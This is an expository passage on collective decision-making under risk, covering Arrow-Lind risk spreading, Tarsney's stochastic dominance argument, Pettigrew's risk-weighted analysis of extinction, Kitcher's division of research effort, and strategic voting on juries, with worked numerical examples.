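Economists have studied a similar question about public projects. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can nearly ignore a project's risk if it divides the gains and losses among enough taxpayers. A person with wealth W and logarithmic utility would give up about σ²/(2W) to avoid a small risk with standard deviation σ. If n people share the risk equally, each bears a standard deviation of σ/n. Together they would give up

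n × (σ/n)² / (2W) = σ² / (2Wn),

which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Suppose a dam is equally likely to gain £20 million or lose £10 million, and each taxpayer has £100,000. The dam gains £5 million on average, with a standard deviation of £15 million. The risk costs taxpayers about £1.1 million in total if 1,000 of them share the result, but only about £1,100 if a million do. A donor that is cautious about the difference its own giving makes is like a taxpayer who treats the project's whole risk as theirs alone.

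The argument holds only if the project's result is independent of people's other income. Suppose each taxpayer's wealth also rises or falls by £10,000 with the economy, and the dam makes its gain only when the economy does well. With a million taxpayers, the added risk costs each of them about £1.50, or £1.5 million in total. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's cost but leaves the total unchanged. If the dam made its gain only when the economy did badly, it would act as insurance and be worth about £1.5 million more than its average return.

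The argument also fails for harms that people can't divide among themselves, as the economist Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1973. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of polluting the water supply, which would harm each person as much as losing £10,000. Each person would pay about £5 to avoid the uncertainty, on top of the average loss of £100. Adding more people doesn't reduce anyone's risk, so the total cost grows with the population.

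Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a related reason for agents that care about the total to act much like expected-utility maximisers. Neither a sure gain of 1 nor an even chance of 3 or nothing stochastically dominates the other. Now suppose the agent is also uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains, and that value doesn't depend on its choice. If the value follows a double exponential distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one, with a standard deviation of about 7, the total is more likely to reach any given level with the gamble than with the sure gain. Any rule that respects stochastic dominance for the total then selects the gamble. Tarsney argues that, with enough background uncertainty, stochastic dominance supports most of expected utility's plausible verdicts but not its most troubling ones about tiny probabilities.

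### Caution and human extinction

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) argues that caution about the total may favour hastening extinction, because a very long and miserable future would be worse. Such caution might seem to favour preventing extinction, since extinction is a harm that people can't divide.

He measures value in years of extremely happy human life and uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5. An agent with this function values an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 35. The last column gives each future's weight in the agent's calculation if the agent does nothing.

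| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the rule gives it only about a fifth as much weight. Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the figure in Pettigrew's formulas, and raises the other probabilities in proportion. The donation raises the expected value by about a billion happy years, but it lowers the risk-weighted value by about nine million because it also makes the miserable future slightly more likely. A donation that raised the probability of extinction by the same amount would have the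 reverse effects.

With these values, the result holds for any exponent above about 1.41. Pettigrew finds that it also holds under large changes in the probability of extinction and in the size of the donation's effect. It depends more on how the two extreme futures compare. With an exponent of 1.5, the result holds if the happy future is 2.5 times as good as he assumed, but not if it is ten times as good. It can also reverse if donations improve the future as well as making extinction less likely.

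These calculations apply to a donor who is cautious and may act on that caution in moral choices. *Expected utility* forbids this, while *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) defends the view that an agent may rationally prefer 2 units of utility for certain to an even chance of 5 or nothing. Pettigrew also suggests that donors who aren't cautious themselves should give extra weight to the caution of the people they affect. He compares them to the leader of eight roped climbers, who should turn back from a dangerous slope if three of the eight would refuse the risk. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) examines extending this idea to future people.

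Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the theory of value or the consequentialism behind it, but he is undecided himself.

### Dividing research effort

When a group wants to find the right answer, the best choice for each member may not be the option most likely to succeed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined the evidence turning against the old phlogiston theory of burning on one day in 1787, so that every rational chemist switched to Lavoisier's theory at almost the same moment. Each chemist would be right to believe the better-supported theory, but the community might learn more if some kept working on the phlogiston theory.

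Suppose two methods succeed independently with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and one researcher is enough to try each. If two researchers both use the likelier method, the group succeeds with probability 0.6. If they split, it fails only when both methods fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76.

The researcher who takes the method less likely to work will probably fail, but raises the group's chance of success by 16 percentage points, whereas joining the first researcher would have added nothing.

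With more researchers, the group has to decide how many to put on each method. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 50% chance of finding the answer if their method can work at all. If all ten use the likelier method, the group succeeds 60% of the time. The group does best with six on that method and four on the other, which raises its chance of success to 74%.

Researchers who want credit may reach this division without anyone directing them. Suppose everyone working on a successful method shares one prize equally. With six researchers on the likelier method and four on the other, no one gains by switching. Each of the six would lower their expected share of the prize from 0.098 to 0.078, and each of the four from 0.094 to 0.085. Kitcher therefore thought that ambition could serve a scientific community better than a pure wish to follow the evidence.

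This depends on researchers knowing how promising each method is and how many others are using it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, which describes work with the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, argues that slightly weakening two key assumptions of such models leads to very different behaviour. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science shape the division along with individual incentives.

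### Voting to make the group right

Members of a jury share a decision as well as an aim. The Condorcet jury theorem states that a majority is more likely to be right than any one member if each has independent evidence that is better than chance. Proofs usually assume that jurors vote for whichever verdict seems more likely to them. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that voting this way can be a mistake even when every juror wants the group to be right.

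A vote matters only when it changes the verdict, so a juror should consider how likely guilt is in that case. Suppose three jurors convict only if all of them vote guilty. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, each juror's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If a juror's evidence points to innocence, that evidence alone implies a 30% chance of guilt. But if the other two vote according to their evidence, her vote matters only when both of them vote guilty. Two pieces of evidence then point to guilt and one to innocence, so the chance of guilt is 70% and she should vote guilty.

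If all three jurors vote according to their evidence, the jury is right 66% of the time. If one always votes guilty and the other two follow their evidence, it is right 70% of the time. But if all three always vote guilty, they convict everyone and are right only half the time. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 3*, warns that jurors who reason this way may distort their information and cause major inefficiencies.

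The jurors can avoid that result by agreeing in advance how each will vote. Because they share an aim, the best combination of voting plans is always a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason that strong collective defeat can't occur among agents with the same expected utilities. But even with the best combination, the jury under this rule is right only 70% of the time, no more often than one juror deciding alone. Under majority rule, each juror can follow her own evidence, and the jury is right 78% of the time.

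Requiring unanimity makes more sense when convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If jurors vote as their own evidence suggests, they convict 3% of innocent defendants under unanimity and 22% under majority rule. If a wrongful conviction is between about 2.3 and 12.7 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should again vote this way, even when unanimity is required.
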